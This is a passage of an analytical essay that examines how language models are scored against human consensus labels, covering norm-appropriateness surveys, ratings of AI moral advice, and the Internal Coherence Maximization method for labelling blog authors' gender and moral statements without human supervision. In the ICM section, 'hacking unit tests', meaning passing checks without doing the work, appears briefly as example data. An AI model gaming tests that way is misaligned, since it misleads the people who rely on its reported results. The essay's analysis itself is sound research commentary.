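| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns or prayers, while most of the models treated it as reading privately during the service. They also suggest that people saw mumbling as the considerate way to talk in a cinema. These explanations are plausible, though the researchers call them speculative. The church example also shows a weakness in the labels, because if some participants imagined a hymn book and others a novel, the average of 6.43 combines answers to two different questions.

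The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between two models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Scoring every model against the same slightly inaccurate survey averages would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Averaging several models' estimates would therefore leave much of the error. Adding people may help more. In a study of headlines chosen to elicit bias, *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports that mixed crowds of people and models were more accurate and fairer.

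### Opinions scored as predictions

The models predicted the average rating, whereas the participants rated how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour. A participant who thought kissing at the movies was perfectly fine, but knew that many others disagreed, would have answered 9 and missed the average by more than four points.

The survey's own figures show how much this matters. The median standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The standard error is the spread of individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, so the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is about

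0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is 0.8 times the standard deviation, or about 1.6 points. That is the expected error of somebody who knows every norm perfectly but reports a personal view. (If 555 people each rated 50 scenarios, there should be 50 ratings per scenario, not 40. That would raise the expected error to 1.8.)

GPT-4.5's error was 0.68. Even if all 555 participants had known the norms perfectly, the model would still have beaten nearly all of them, provided their personal views varied independently from one scenario to the next. So the result can't show that the model knows the norms better than they do. A program that always predicted the majority's verdict on toxic comments beat the average rater for much the same reason.

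Under the same assumptions, GPT-4.5's performance is more usefully described as about equal to the average rating of six or seven randomly chosen Americans, which would come about as close to the survey result. Averaging helps because it cancels much of the variation between individuals. This accuracy is valuable to a researcher who needs quick estimates for thousands of scenarios, but few people would call it superhuman if a group of seven people achieved it.

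Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, although they also write that the prompt presented "the exact task given to human participants". They argue that a rating of appropriateness reports a shared norm more than a personal preference. On this view, each participant was also estimating what society accepts, and a rating far from the average is a poor estimate.

This is partly right. Someone who enjoys belching may still give belching at a job interview a 0. But the researchers also cite work on pluralistic ignorance, which points the other way. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another, so their own views differ from their beliefs about everyone else's. People also use scales differently, so two participants who agree completely about a norm may answer 6 and 8.

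### Asking people what others think

One way to test the defence is to ask people whether they agree with a statement and whether they think most other people would. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) did this with 2,046 Americans and 4,407 statements that might pass for common sense. They put the same two questions to 35 language models.

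People distinguished between agreeing with a statement and thinking most others would agree. Of those who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% agreed with it, but 95% thought most others would. For "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", the figures were 89% and 100%.

The researchers gave each person and model two scores. "Consensus" is how often their own view matched the majority's, and "awareness" is how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. The two combine into a measure of common sense:

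commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

On this measure, the models lost their near-total advantage over people, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of participants, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third.

The change of task is probably only one of the reasons. Most of these models were older than the ones Strimling and colleagues tested, though GPT-5 was in both studies. The statements were about common sense in general, including many aphorisms, and the answers were yes or no. Also, the combined score still penalises independent opinions. Someone who predicts the majority every time but shares its view on only 64% of statements gets √(0.64 × 1), or 80%.

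Strimling and colleagues recommend a cleaner comparison, in which people and models both predict the average rating. People who knew the norms perfectly and could answer with decimals would miss the survey averages by only about 0.26 points, because those averages come from a sample. GPT-4.5 missed them by 0.68, so a person could do much better than the model.

### Ninety societies

Three of the same researchers have since tested newer models outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. The models again estimated average ratings, this time for each society.

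| Model | Size of differences between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation across societies | Respondents beaten, average society | Respondents beaten, lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% | 4% and 99% |

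The first column shows that the models underestimated the differences between societies. The second shows that they were poor at judging which societies accept a given behaviour more than others. Within a single society, however, their estimates correlated strongly with the survey averages, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

These results are compatible because ratings depend more on the situation than on the country. Suppose people everywhere rate laughing at a party around +2 and laughing at a funeral around −2, with small differences between countries. A model that gave the same two answers for every country would score well in each one without capturing any of those differences. A high score in one country, such as the one in the US study, is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to predict cultural differences.

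The comparison with individuals is just as uninformative here. Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed more respondents than the other three models did, but it had the lowest correlation across societies. All four models tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than people did. This bias was smallest in Claude's estimates, so they were closer to the averages even though they captured cultural differences no better.

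The models did best on behaviour that people consider vulgar. For example, GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over kissing, so the training data contains more about them. Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

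The survey is a limited source of reference labels because its samples were not nationally representative and, on average, 70% of respondents were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students and compared its estimates with students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked knowledge of particular societies or had it but failed to use it. *The Culture Within* (2026) introduces a benchmark for distinguishing these explanations. The benchmark covers 75 countries and sometimes gives the model a false statement about a local norm to test whether the statement overrides the model's knowledge.

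An average, like a majority vote, hides how far people disagree. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple changes to the prompt help models reproduce the full range of answers. A model can also identify a norm correctly and still mispredict what happens when somebody breaks it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that models overestimate how much people punish and intervene.

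### When responses settle the matter

All these studies treat the average rating as correct. Whether it deserves that status depends on what kind of concept appropriateness is.

Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how people would respond to it. The lecture notes *Wright self knowledge* give "humorous", "fashionable" and "nauseating" as plausible examples. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) sets out the general scheme, in which something has the attribute if it is disposed to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. For instance, a joke might be funny if it would amuse people who understand the language and are not distracted or grieving.

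The scheme allows individuals to be wrong, as when a grieving listener misses that a joke is funny. It rules out error only by suitable people in suitable conditions, because their responses make the answer correct.

A response-dependent account has to say who the suitable judges are without already assuming that they are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* warns against defining the conditions as whatever it takes to get the answer right. Circularity, for example, doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, even though a shape is circular if and only if perfect judges of circularity, in perfect conditions, would believe it is.

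If "appropriate" means "accepted by people here", the members of the society decide the correct label, and a survey can sample their views. As with other consensus labels, a program could then be more accurate than any individual, but not than the society as a whole. Somebody must still decide which responses to count. If most people privately don't mind phones at the dinner table but believe that everyone else does, the average of their own views will differ from the average of their predictions about others, and there is some case for calling either one the norm.

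People also use "appropriate" to express their own judgment. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, white residents answering a survey would probably have rated it highly inappropriate for a Black passenger to sit at the front of a bus. A program that predicted those ratings would have been accurate about what the residents accepted. Rosa Parks also knew what they accepted, and she refused to give up her seat because she disagreed with it.

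The gap between a survey and the correct answer is even wider for moral rightness. Some philosophers do think rightness is response-dependent. According to *Response Dependence*, they hold that an action is wrong because it would cause a certain emotional response in an observer under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes versions based on the responses of people as they are, people idealised in a morally neutral way, and virtuous people.

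A theory of ethics can make rightness depend on the responses of human judges and still give no support to scoring a model against a poll. If the judges are actual people, slavery was right wherever enough people approved of it, which few would accept. If they are idealised, for example as fully informed and impartial, a survey cannot recruit them. If they are virtuous, a researcher must decide who is virtuous before collecting any labels, and people who disagree about morality will often disagree about that too. Philosophers who think moral facts do not depend on responses at all have even less reason to treat an average opinion as the right answer.

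### Approval of moral advice

Other studies skip the reference label and ask people to rate a model's moral advice. The best-known, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

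The journal article's title rightly says "perceived moral expertise", while The Decoder's headline describes better moral reasoning. A high rating for "correct" means the raters thought the advice was correct. If they shared a prejudice, advice that confirmed it could score higher than advice that challenged it.

Readers may also be rating the writing. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the style of the language drove this preference.

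Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example. They also used only dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and recruited raters with more relevant experience, including 17 ethics scholars and clergy. Without knowing the source, participants rated the two advisers about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

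This is better evidence that the advice is good, since specialists are more likely to notice a bad argument. But it does not establish a correct answer, because specialists also disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say.

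In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, approval of the same advice changed when participants knew who had written it. Two groups compared a model's advice with that of a human expert, Appiah. In the group that didn't know the sources, 46.3% of choices favoured Appiah. In the group that did, 53.2% favoured him, so the majority shifted from the model to the human expert.

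## The gender of blog authors

Bloggers enter their own gender, so the label doesn't depend on what readers think, and a program that predicts it can be more accurate than any panel of readers. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have used this task as a stand-in for future work that people won't be able to check. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Wen, Ankner and colleagues gave a language model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Without human-supplied labels to learn from, the model picked out the man's post about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

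The researchers were not trying to build a better gender classifier. They wanted to know how much of the skill a pretrained model already has. Such a model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but has had no further training for any particular task. It may have picked up skills that don't show when somebody simply asks a question. Developers usually bring these skills out by training the model on human labels, but if the labellers are wrong 40% of the time, the model may learn their mistakes as well. Unsupervised elicitation does without human labels altogether. (In a related approach, weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels.)

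### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. The first ingredient is mutual predictability. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other items with their labels, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the hidden one. It does this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

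P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

where D is the labelled set, xᵢ an item and yᵢ its label. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so zero is the best possible total. The total is high when all the labels follow one pattern that the model recognises.

Unfortunately, labelling everything "true" is also a pattern. The second ingredient, logical consistency, is there to exclude it. The researchers supply a simple rule, for example that post A cannot be both more and less likely than post B to have a male author, and I(D) counts the violations. The overall score is

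U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. The researchers started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

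(Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work.) Exactly one of the first two statements must be true, and exactly one of the last two, so only four of the 16 possible sets of labels are consistent. The table shows scores for three of these and for one inconsistent set, using invented probabilities and α = 50.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | Violations | Score |
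|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the intended answer. The second is just as regular, since it always calls the worse conduct more harmless, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The third follows no pattern. The last row contradicts itself and still gets the best score, because the penalty for four violations (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice) is small compared with 50 times the predictability. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly as well.

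With 1,000 items there are far too many sets of labels to try, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few items at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent options for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
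4. If the overall score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).
5. It lowers T, called the temperature, and goes back to step 2.

At step n the temperature is 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n), with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only a 6% chance at the hundredth. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search leave a mediocre set of labels that no single change would improve. ICM also recovers from a bad start because it can revisit old labels. In a test on common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

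### Two posts, one by a man

The posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, a collection of 681,288 posts by 19,320 people on blogger.com, gathered in August 2004. Each blog is a separate file named with the gender, age, industry and astrological sign that the blogger provided. The collection has equal numbers of men and women in each of three age groups. The reference labels are the self-reported genders, limited to "male" and "female". Nobody checked them, so a man who posed as a woman online is labeled female.

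For each pair of posts, the model or person had to pick the one more likely to have been written by a man. The first three rows of the table give the accuracy of Llama, one of Meta's open models, after training on different sets of labels.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama with the reference labels | 80.5% |
| Llama with ICM's labels | 79.7% |
| Llama with GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% |
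| Human annotators | 60% |

GPT-4o answered ten times for each pair, and its most frequent answer became the label. ICM did slightly better than these labels and almost as well as the reference labels.

AUC measures how often a model chooses correctly from such pairs of posts, so 79.7% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80. On single posts, the model would be right about 72% of the time if its scores for men's and women's posts followed bell curves of equal width.

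The human figure comes from five annotators the researchers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. All were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They labelled 100 test pairs and another 48 pairs intended as training examples, and they scored only 53.8% on those 48.

That second figure helps show how the researchers calculated the first. A single collective answer for each of the 48 pairs could not give 53.8%, because 25 right answers would be 52.1% and 26 would be 54.2%. But 129 right out of 240 individual labels is 53.8%. The human scores therefore seem to be averages over the five annotators, and a majority vote might have done better.

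The margin of error depends on how often the five agreed. If they always gave the same answer, the test contained only 100 independent judgements. The standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

and the 95% margin about 9.6 points either way. If all 500 judgements were independent, the margin would be 4.3 points. The annotators' accuracy on pairs like these was thus probably somewhere between 50% and 70%, and even 70% is well below the model's score. Chance in the choice of pairs doesn't explain the gap.

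The margin does not account for which people were chosen. Five annotators are a small sample, and the paper doesn't give their individual scores, so readers can't judge how much people differ. Like the judges of the dating-site photographs, the annotators had no practice with feedback. People can do better with other material. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) found that people were generally accurate about Twitter users.

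Making people choose for every pair may also hide what they do know. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) describes three volunteers who read 300 reviews and could not agree about 55 of them. They attributed only 35 reviews to women, but were right about all 35. The volunteers evidently recognised some easy cases, though the paper may be right to conclude that machines are better at the task.

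### Somebody knew the answer

Wen and colleagues could check their result because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which the annotators had to guess. The researchers hid the file names, which gave each blogger's gender, from the model during labelling and then used them to score it. The dating-site study used profiles in the same way. Both tasks were beyond the people who had only the post or the photograph, but the people being labelled knew the answers.

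This makes blog authorship a convenient test, but also unlike the tasks for which the researchers designed ICM. They also tried the method on pairs of chatbot answers, to judge which was more helpful and harmless. A model trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the reference label for each test pair was the majority vote of four people. So training on ICM's labels worked better than training on individual annotators' labels for predicting a panel's opinion, which is different from discovering a fact the annotators didn't know.

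The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, without human labels for what makes an answer helpful, harmless and honest. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another model, which Anthropic had built to grade answers, gave the scores. Somebody could check its grade for a coding answer by running the code, but there is no file name or other record to show whether an answer to a delicate question is safe.

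### Was the coherence necessary?

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a follow-up that tested simpler methods on the same data. Fabien Roger co-wrote both this paper and the original. In one of the methods, bootstrapping, the model first labels some items without examples. It then labels items again with those labels as examples in a new prompt, and repeats this once or twice. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, though it may raise it indirectly.

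On the blog posts, a single round of bootstrapping matched the accuracy of prompts that contained the reference labels, as long as the researchers also removed contradictions or kept only the model's most confident answers. Examples with random labels made the model less accurate than no examples.

The model also needed less help than the original paper suggested:

| Method on the blog posts | Wen and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
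|---|---|---|
| No examples | about 65% | about 75% |
| Many examples with reference labels | about 80% | about 78% |

The gap that ICM had to close was 15 points in the original results but is only about three in the new ones, which is too small to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. With the right prompt, the model already had most of the skill. Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why their figures differ, but they suspect the original prompt, which ended with a stray space. In ordinary text, a number often follows such a space, so Llama tends to predict a number where the task calls for "True" or "False".

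They then tried to reproduce ICM with Wen and colleagues' released code. On the blog posts, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%, the same as the human annotators. On the chatbot answers, it reached about 75% and then fell to 46%, which is worse than guessing. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other people had reported similar trouble. Stopping at the peak doesn't solve the problem, because finding the peak requires reference labels.

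The failure may lie in the released code rather than the method. Wen and colleagues write that they had thought their results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments on files with the labels deleted, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different model. But even if ICM works, the follow-up gives little reason to use it. ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256 items, because each step requires new predictions for every label so far. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

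Roger drew a similar conclusion in a forum post on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, writing that the follow-up had made him "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another researcher who had replicated the work replied that consistency and the words naming the task, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", seemed to matter much more.

The finding that a language model beats these five human annotators at this task still holds, because the simpler methods also reached about 78%. But their similar accuracy casts doubt on how much ICM contributed.

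### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined somebody who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", which was always the preferred poem. The instructions were only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

A person given the same instructions would have failed too, since nothing in them hints at the sun. But the experiment shows that the search looks for labels that are highly predictable to the model, such as those that follow what it has learned about good poems from all the writing about poetry it has seen. Labels that follow the poems' length or sadness might also be highly predictable. Labels that follow the sun would be coherent too, but the model doesn't associate the sun with "better".

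The researchers call this salience, and ICM can recover only a concept that is salient to the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the idea, arguing that methods of this kind in effect choose the labels with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model already predicts. A short description is often a sign of truth, which is why scientists like simple theories, but a popular misconception can have one too.

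The score doesn't show when the salient concept is the wrong one. If ICM had sorted the poems neatly by rhyme, mutual predictability would be high and there would be no contradictions, just as in a successful run. Only the person who likes suns could tell that something had gone wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Wen and colleagues accept that the method gives developers "limited control" over the resulting model. They still want people to write the task description and check that the model has interpreted it as intended.

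Better instructions would probably have solved the poem task, because the model already has the concept of the sun. But naming the concept is not always enough. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports stress tests in which most methods found the most salient feature of the data even when the prompt specified a different one. This matters even more when the labels concern right and wrong, a use that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) explores.

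### By a man, or like a man?

For the blog posts, the task's wording and the bloggers' labels both concern the author's gender. But whether a post sounds masculine is a closely related concept, and language models have certainly learned it. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models infer about people from their questions, found that models guessed "female" for questions that seemed to come from a nurse, a carer or somebody planning a honeymoon.

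Mutual predictability can favour the stereotype over the truth. Take 100 pairs, and suppose that the man's post sounds more masculine in 80 of them and the woman's does in the other 20. One set of labels follows the stereotype throughout and is wrong about those 20. Because it has no exceptions, the model might assign each label a probability of 0.85, which gives

100 × ln 0.85 ≈ −16

The other set is entirely correct. Its exceptions blur the pattern, so the model might assign 0.75 to each of the 80 typical labels and 0.25 to each of the 20 atypical ones:

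80 × ln 0.75 + 20 × ln 0.25 ≈ −51

Both sets are free of contradictions, so ICM would give the stereotyped set the better score. That set would be 80% accurate, about the figure that Wen and colleagues report, and all its mistakes would be about men and women whose writing doesn't fit the model's stereotypes.

The paper doesn't break down the errors, so it doesn't show whether this happened, but another of its experiments provides some evidence that it did. The researchers changed some of the reference labels for their benchmark tasks at random until the set had as many errors as ICM's labels. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples for the model. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely, which would mean that ICM's errors are the kind the model tends to make.

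Training on the reference labels did hardly better than ICM, at 80.5%. The model couldn't find much more in the posts even when it learned from the right answers, so a reliance on stereotypes may be due to the limits of the posts as much as to the method. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* reports on an online game in which thousands of players guessed the sex of Twitter users from their tweets. More than 10% of the users did not write in the way that the players associated with their sex.

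There may not be one masculine way of writing either. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) grouped 14,000 Twitter users by their language and found many groups that were mostly one gender. Some of these groups used words in ways that directly conflicted with the overall pattern for that gender. A search for a single coherent concept works badly when a category contains several.

If someone used a classifier that detects masculine-sounding prose to determine bloggers' gender, it would most often be wrong about women who blog about politics and men who blog about their families. Most of these errors, like the face classifiers' mistakes about darker-skinned politicians, don't depend on any contested view of gender.

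### Topic, genre and age

In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed a corpus of blogs from 2004 that Wen and colleagues later used. Men wrote more about politics, business, religion and the internet, and women wrote more about conversations, home life, fun and romance. Men also used more articles and prepositions, and women used more pronouns. A program predicted a blogger's gender with 80.5% accuracy from word counts alone.

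That happens to match Llama's figure with reference labels. The tasks differ, because the older program judged one blogger at a time but had all of that person's posts, about 7,300 words on average. Even so, a program that counted words in 2007 was already more accurate than people are when they read a pair of posts. A program can be "strongly superhuman" at this task, as Wen and colleagues put it, without deeply understanding the prose.

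Argamon and colleagues could not separate style from subject. When they controlled for one, the effect of the other nearly disappeared. In *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, Herring and Paolillo (2006) tried to separate the two using 127 entries, about half of them diary entries and half comments on outside events. The supposedly female features, such as "I" and "she", were more common in the diary entries, and the supposedly male ones, such as "the" and numbers, were more common in the commentary. After controlling for the type of entry, the researchers found no detectable difference by gender, though their sample was small enough to miss a modest one. But women wrote more of the diaries and men wrote nearly all of the commentary blogs, so a program could predict gender fairly well by recognising the genre.

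Gianfortoni, Adamson and Rosé (2011), in *Modeling of Stylistic Variation in Social Media with Stretchy Patterns*, used the Blog Authorship Corpus to test the influence of topic on gender classification. They treated a blogger's occupation as a rough guide to the blog's topic and chose equal numbers of men and women from each of ten occupations. Classifiers based on words or pairs of words, trained on 3,000 individual posts, were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers' own method, which looks for loose patterns of words with gaps between them, reached 59%.

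A second experiment in the same paper suggests that words carry some information about gender within an occupation, but that this information doesn't transfer well from one occupation to another. With fewer training posts and the same balance of occupations, the classifier based on single words scored 61%. Its score fell to 51% only when the test posts came from an occupation missing from the training data. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) cites other studies in which gender classifiers did worse on new collections of text but still beat chance, and takes this as evidence of gender differences that go beyond genre and subject.

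Age is a further complication. Argamon and colleagues looked at 316 words that were informative about both age and gender. Except for "husband", every word that women used more was also used more by younger bloggers. If a pair contains posts by a 15-year-old boy and a 40-year-old woman, the boy's post may well look like the one the woman wrote.

Llama can draw on much more than word counts, and nobody has shown that its accuracy would fall as far as the 2011 classifiers' did. Researchers could test this by pairing posts that cover similar topics and whose authors have the same age and occupation. If the model still scored 80%, it would be detecting something subtler than topic. Researchers should also give human annotators the same pairs, since people who rely on topic would lose that clue too.

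### Had the model seen the answers?

Llama's training text may have included some of the test posts, perhaps labeled with the blogger's gender. The posts were on the public web for years before Meta trained Llama, and the corpus is free to download, with the gender in every file name. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the posts were included because Meta has not released the training text.

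They give several reasons not to worry about such contamination, but none of them is about the blogs. They note that without examples the model was close to guessing on their three main benchmarks, but on the blog posts it was right about 65% of the time by their measurement and 75% by the later one. They also note that the data for the Claude assistant was certainly not in Claude's training text, which has no bearing on a public corpus from 2004.

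The score itself is a better reason to doubt memorisation. A model that had memorised which blogger was which should do much better than 80%, particularly after seeing many correct examples. The word-counting program also reached 80.5% on bloggers it had not been trained on, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the result. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reports that language models guessed the sex, income and location of Reddit users with up to 85% accuracy, and likewise attributes this to inference. Partial memorisation could still have added a few points, which matters because the methods in this experiment differ by only a few points. Testing on posts written after the model's training, by people willing to state their gender, would remove that uncertainty.

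## Moral and political statements labelled without human supervision

The file names in the blog corpus include each author's gender, so researchers could check the labels a model had given the posts without human help. No such record exists for a claim like "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Alizadeh and colleagues applied the same search for coherent labels, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), to moral judgements.

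They used four open models, two Llama models plus Mistral and OLMo2, in their base versions, before any training as assistants. They scored ICM's labels against three collections:

| Collection | Example | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank | It's polite to quit a job with no notice | Crowd workers' judgements |
| ETHICS | Feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat was clearly wrong | Crowd workers and Reddit users, where they largely agreed |
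| Human-rights statements | Women have the right to equal pay | An assumption that every group has every right |

### Agreement with the Norm Bank

On a random sample of 2,024 Norm Bank statements, ICM's labels matched at least 81% of the reference labels for all four models. Without examples, the smaller Llama model did only slightly better than chance and the larger one scored about 75%. The assistant versions of the models also scored below ICM, even with many labelled examples in the prompt. Models trained on human labels did about as well as ICM or slightly worse.

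*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements that researchers compiled to train a model called Delphi. Many of the Norm Bank's true-or-false statements began as crowd workers' rules of thumb, such as "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend". The researchers' software then reversed the judgement to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and gave the new statement the opposite label. A model can therefore label many statements correctly by recognising which version sounds like something people would say.

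Delphi, trained on about 400,000 of these statements, matched 98% of the labels on new ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, matched 82% after seeing 30 labelled examples. The test samples differ from the one Alizadeh and colleagues used, but 81% is evidently far from the best possible score. Matching models trained on human labels is also less impressive if those models scored far below 98%.

Delphi's makers call the Norm Bank descriptive. It records what crowd workers thought, and they do not endorse any particular judgement as correct.

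### A benchmark without the disputes

ETHICS divides its scenarios by moral theory. Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five parts, and ICM improved on the base models' unaided answers in all of them:

| Part of ETHICS | Model | No examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Mistral | 67% | 96% |
| Commonsense morality | Llama, smaller | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and justice | Llama, smaller | about 58% | 80% |
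| Utilitarianism | Llama, larger | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral | 49% | 60% |

Only models trained on human labels did better, and training on ICM's labels closed most of that gap.

The utilitarian items involve judging which of two events is more pleasant for the person describing them, such as playing with a little brother who giggles or with one who then naps without whining. A model may score low on these items because the two events are similar. Alizadeh and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people, which the items hardly require.

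The high scores on commonsense morality need more careful interpretation because the benchmark excludes disputed cases. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had several crowd workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. They kept longer stories from a Reddit forum only if at least 100 users had voted on who was in the wrong and at least 95% agreed. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts.

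As in the comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers, a high score on the remaining statements is no evidence of how the model would label disputed ones.

Even the remaining labels are not universal. They come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels for commonsense morality. Mistral scored 96% on a different sample. Taken at face value, that score would make the model superhuman compared with the Indian annotators, but it would be odd to conclude that Mistral is better at judging morality than they are.

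Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 disputed Reddit stories as a separate test of whether models can detect disagreement. They used each model's uncertainty to distinguish disputed stories from clear ones, and got AUCs between 0.56 and 0.69. Those models are long out of date, but the stories would still make a good test for ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues report no results on them.

### Every right for every group

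For the third test, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as women, refugees and people from North Korea, to make 8,094 statements. Delphi's makers had devised the test to measure bias. They assumed that every group has every right and counted any other answer as an error. The average error rates were 11.97% for the base models, 9.85% for the assistant versions and 4.1% for ICM.

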